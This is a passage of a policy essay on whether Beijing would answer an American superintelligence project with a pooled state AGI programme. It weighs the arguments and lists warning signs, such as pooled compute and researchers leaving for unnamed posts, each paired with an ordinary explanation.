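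Beijing is probably not easy to provoke, however. A congressional commission called for an American AGI project in 2024, and in November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission to use AI in science, which his government compared to the Manhattan Project. No visible Chinese programme followed. Li, at a Chinese state think tank, answered that the competition was "not a sprint" but a protracted war, and that such comparisons might be little more than a political rallying point.

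Neither was a fair test, because Washington has never itself tried to build superintelligence and was licensing H200 sales to China during the same period. An American programme that openly aimed at domination would provoke Beijing far more.

The opposite view is that China would race whatever America did. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that the Party would "wake up" to AGI, and he wanted America to build a large lead that it could later use to work on safety. If he is right, American restraint would only give up that lead. Some evidence supports this view. Chinese laboratories say they want AGI, officials pushed them to match Mythos, and Stalin's early project shows that a rival may start before anyone provokes it.

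A government determined to race would not have turned away hundreds of thousands of H200s. Aschenbrenner's defenders can reply that Beijing's awakening is still to come, which makes his prediction hard to refute. Yet by late 2026 Beijing had seen two more years of rapid progress and an American model with alarming hacking abilities, and it was still dividing its imported chips among competing companies.

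Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI would probably keep working towards AGI even if Washington did nothing, because they have their own ambitions and investors. Whether Beijing merges them seems to depend much more on what America does. An openly declared American superintelligence project would make a Chinese programme much more likely, because it would give Beijing a threat to respond to and an example to follow. A breakthrough by a private American laboratory might have a similar effect, and Washington couldn't prevent that just by avoiding a state project.

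### Signs of a change of course

ChinaTalk would take notice if the government or major investors began concentrating resources while changing their public tone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite freely available models, staff moving between laboratories and limited state investment as evidence that there is no race yet, so a reversal of any of these would be a warning. Each sign in the table could also have an ordinary cause.

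| Sign | Criterion | Ordinary explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The Standing Committee puts one official in charge of AI across all ministries | One command | It wants better regulation |
| Alibaba and ByteDance stop receiving Huawei chips they have ordered, and cloud prices jump | Pooled compute | Factories have run short of memory |
| Several laboratories stop releasing open models within a few months of one another | No rivals | They want customers to pay |
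| Leading researchers stop publishing and leave their employers for unnamed posts | Pooled staff | They have founded start-ups |
| A builder adds guarded housing to a data centre of several gigawatts | Pooled compute and staff | Commercial demand is high and the site is remote |
| The PLA orders one huge training cluster instead of many small prototypes | Pooled compute | It wants to run existing models on its own network |

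Speeches should count for less than any of these signs. Xi already praises the concentration of resources, and a new slogan about AGI might bring only more local subsidies. Two or three signs together would be much stronger evidence than one, especially if chips and researchers disappeared from the market at the same time.

Some actions would also suggest that Beijing was preparing to accept limits, such as proposing a maximum size for training runs, letting foreign inspectors into a data centre, or publishing rules for models that a laboratory uses only internally. Each of these would require a concession, whereas Defence Minister Dong Jun's call in September for more international risk assessment and rules on AI, reported by The Straits Times, did not.

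Who gets the H200s waiting in Hong Kong may be an early test of whether Beijing will pool its compute, if it admits them after the February 2027 deadline for rented chips. Giving ten companies 10,000 chips each would continue the present policy, but putting 100,000 in a single cluster would be the clearest sign so far that pooling had begun.
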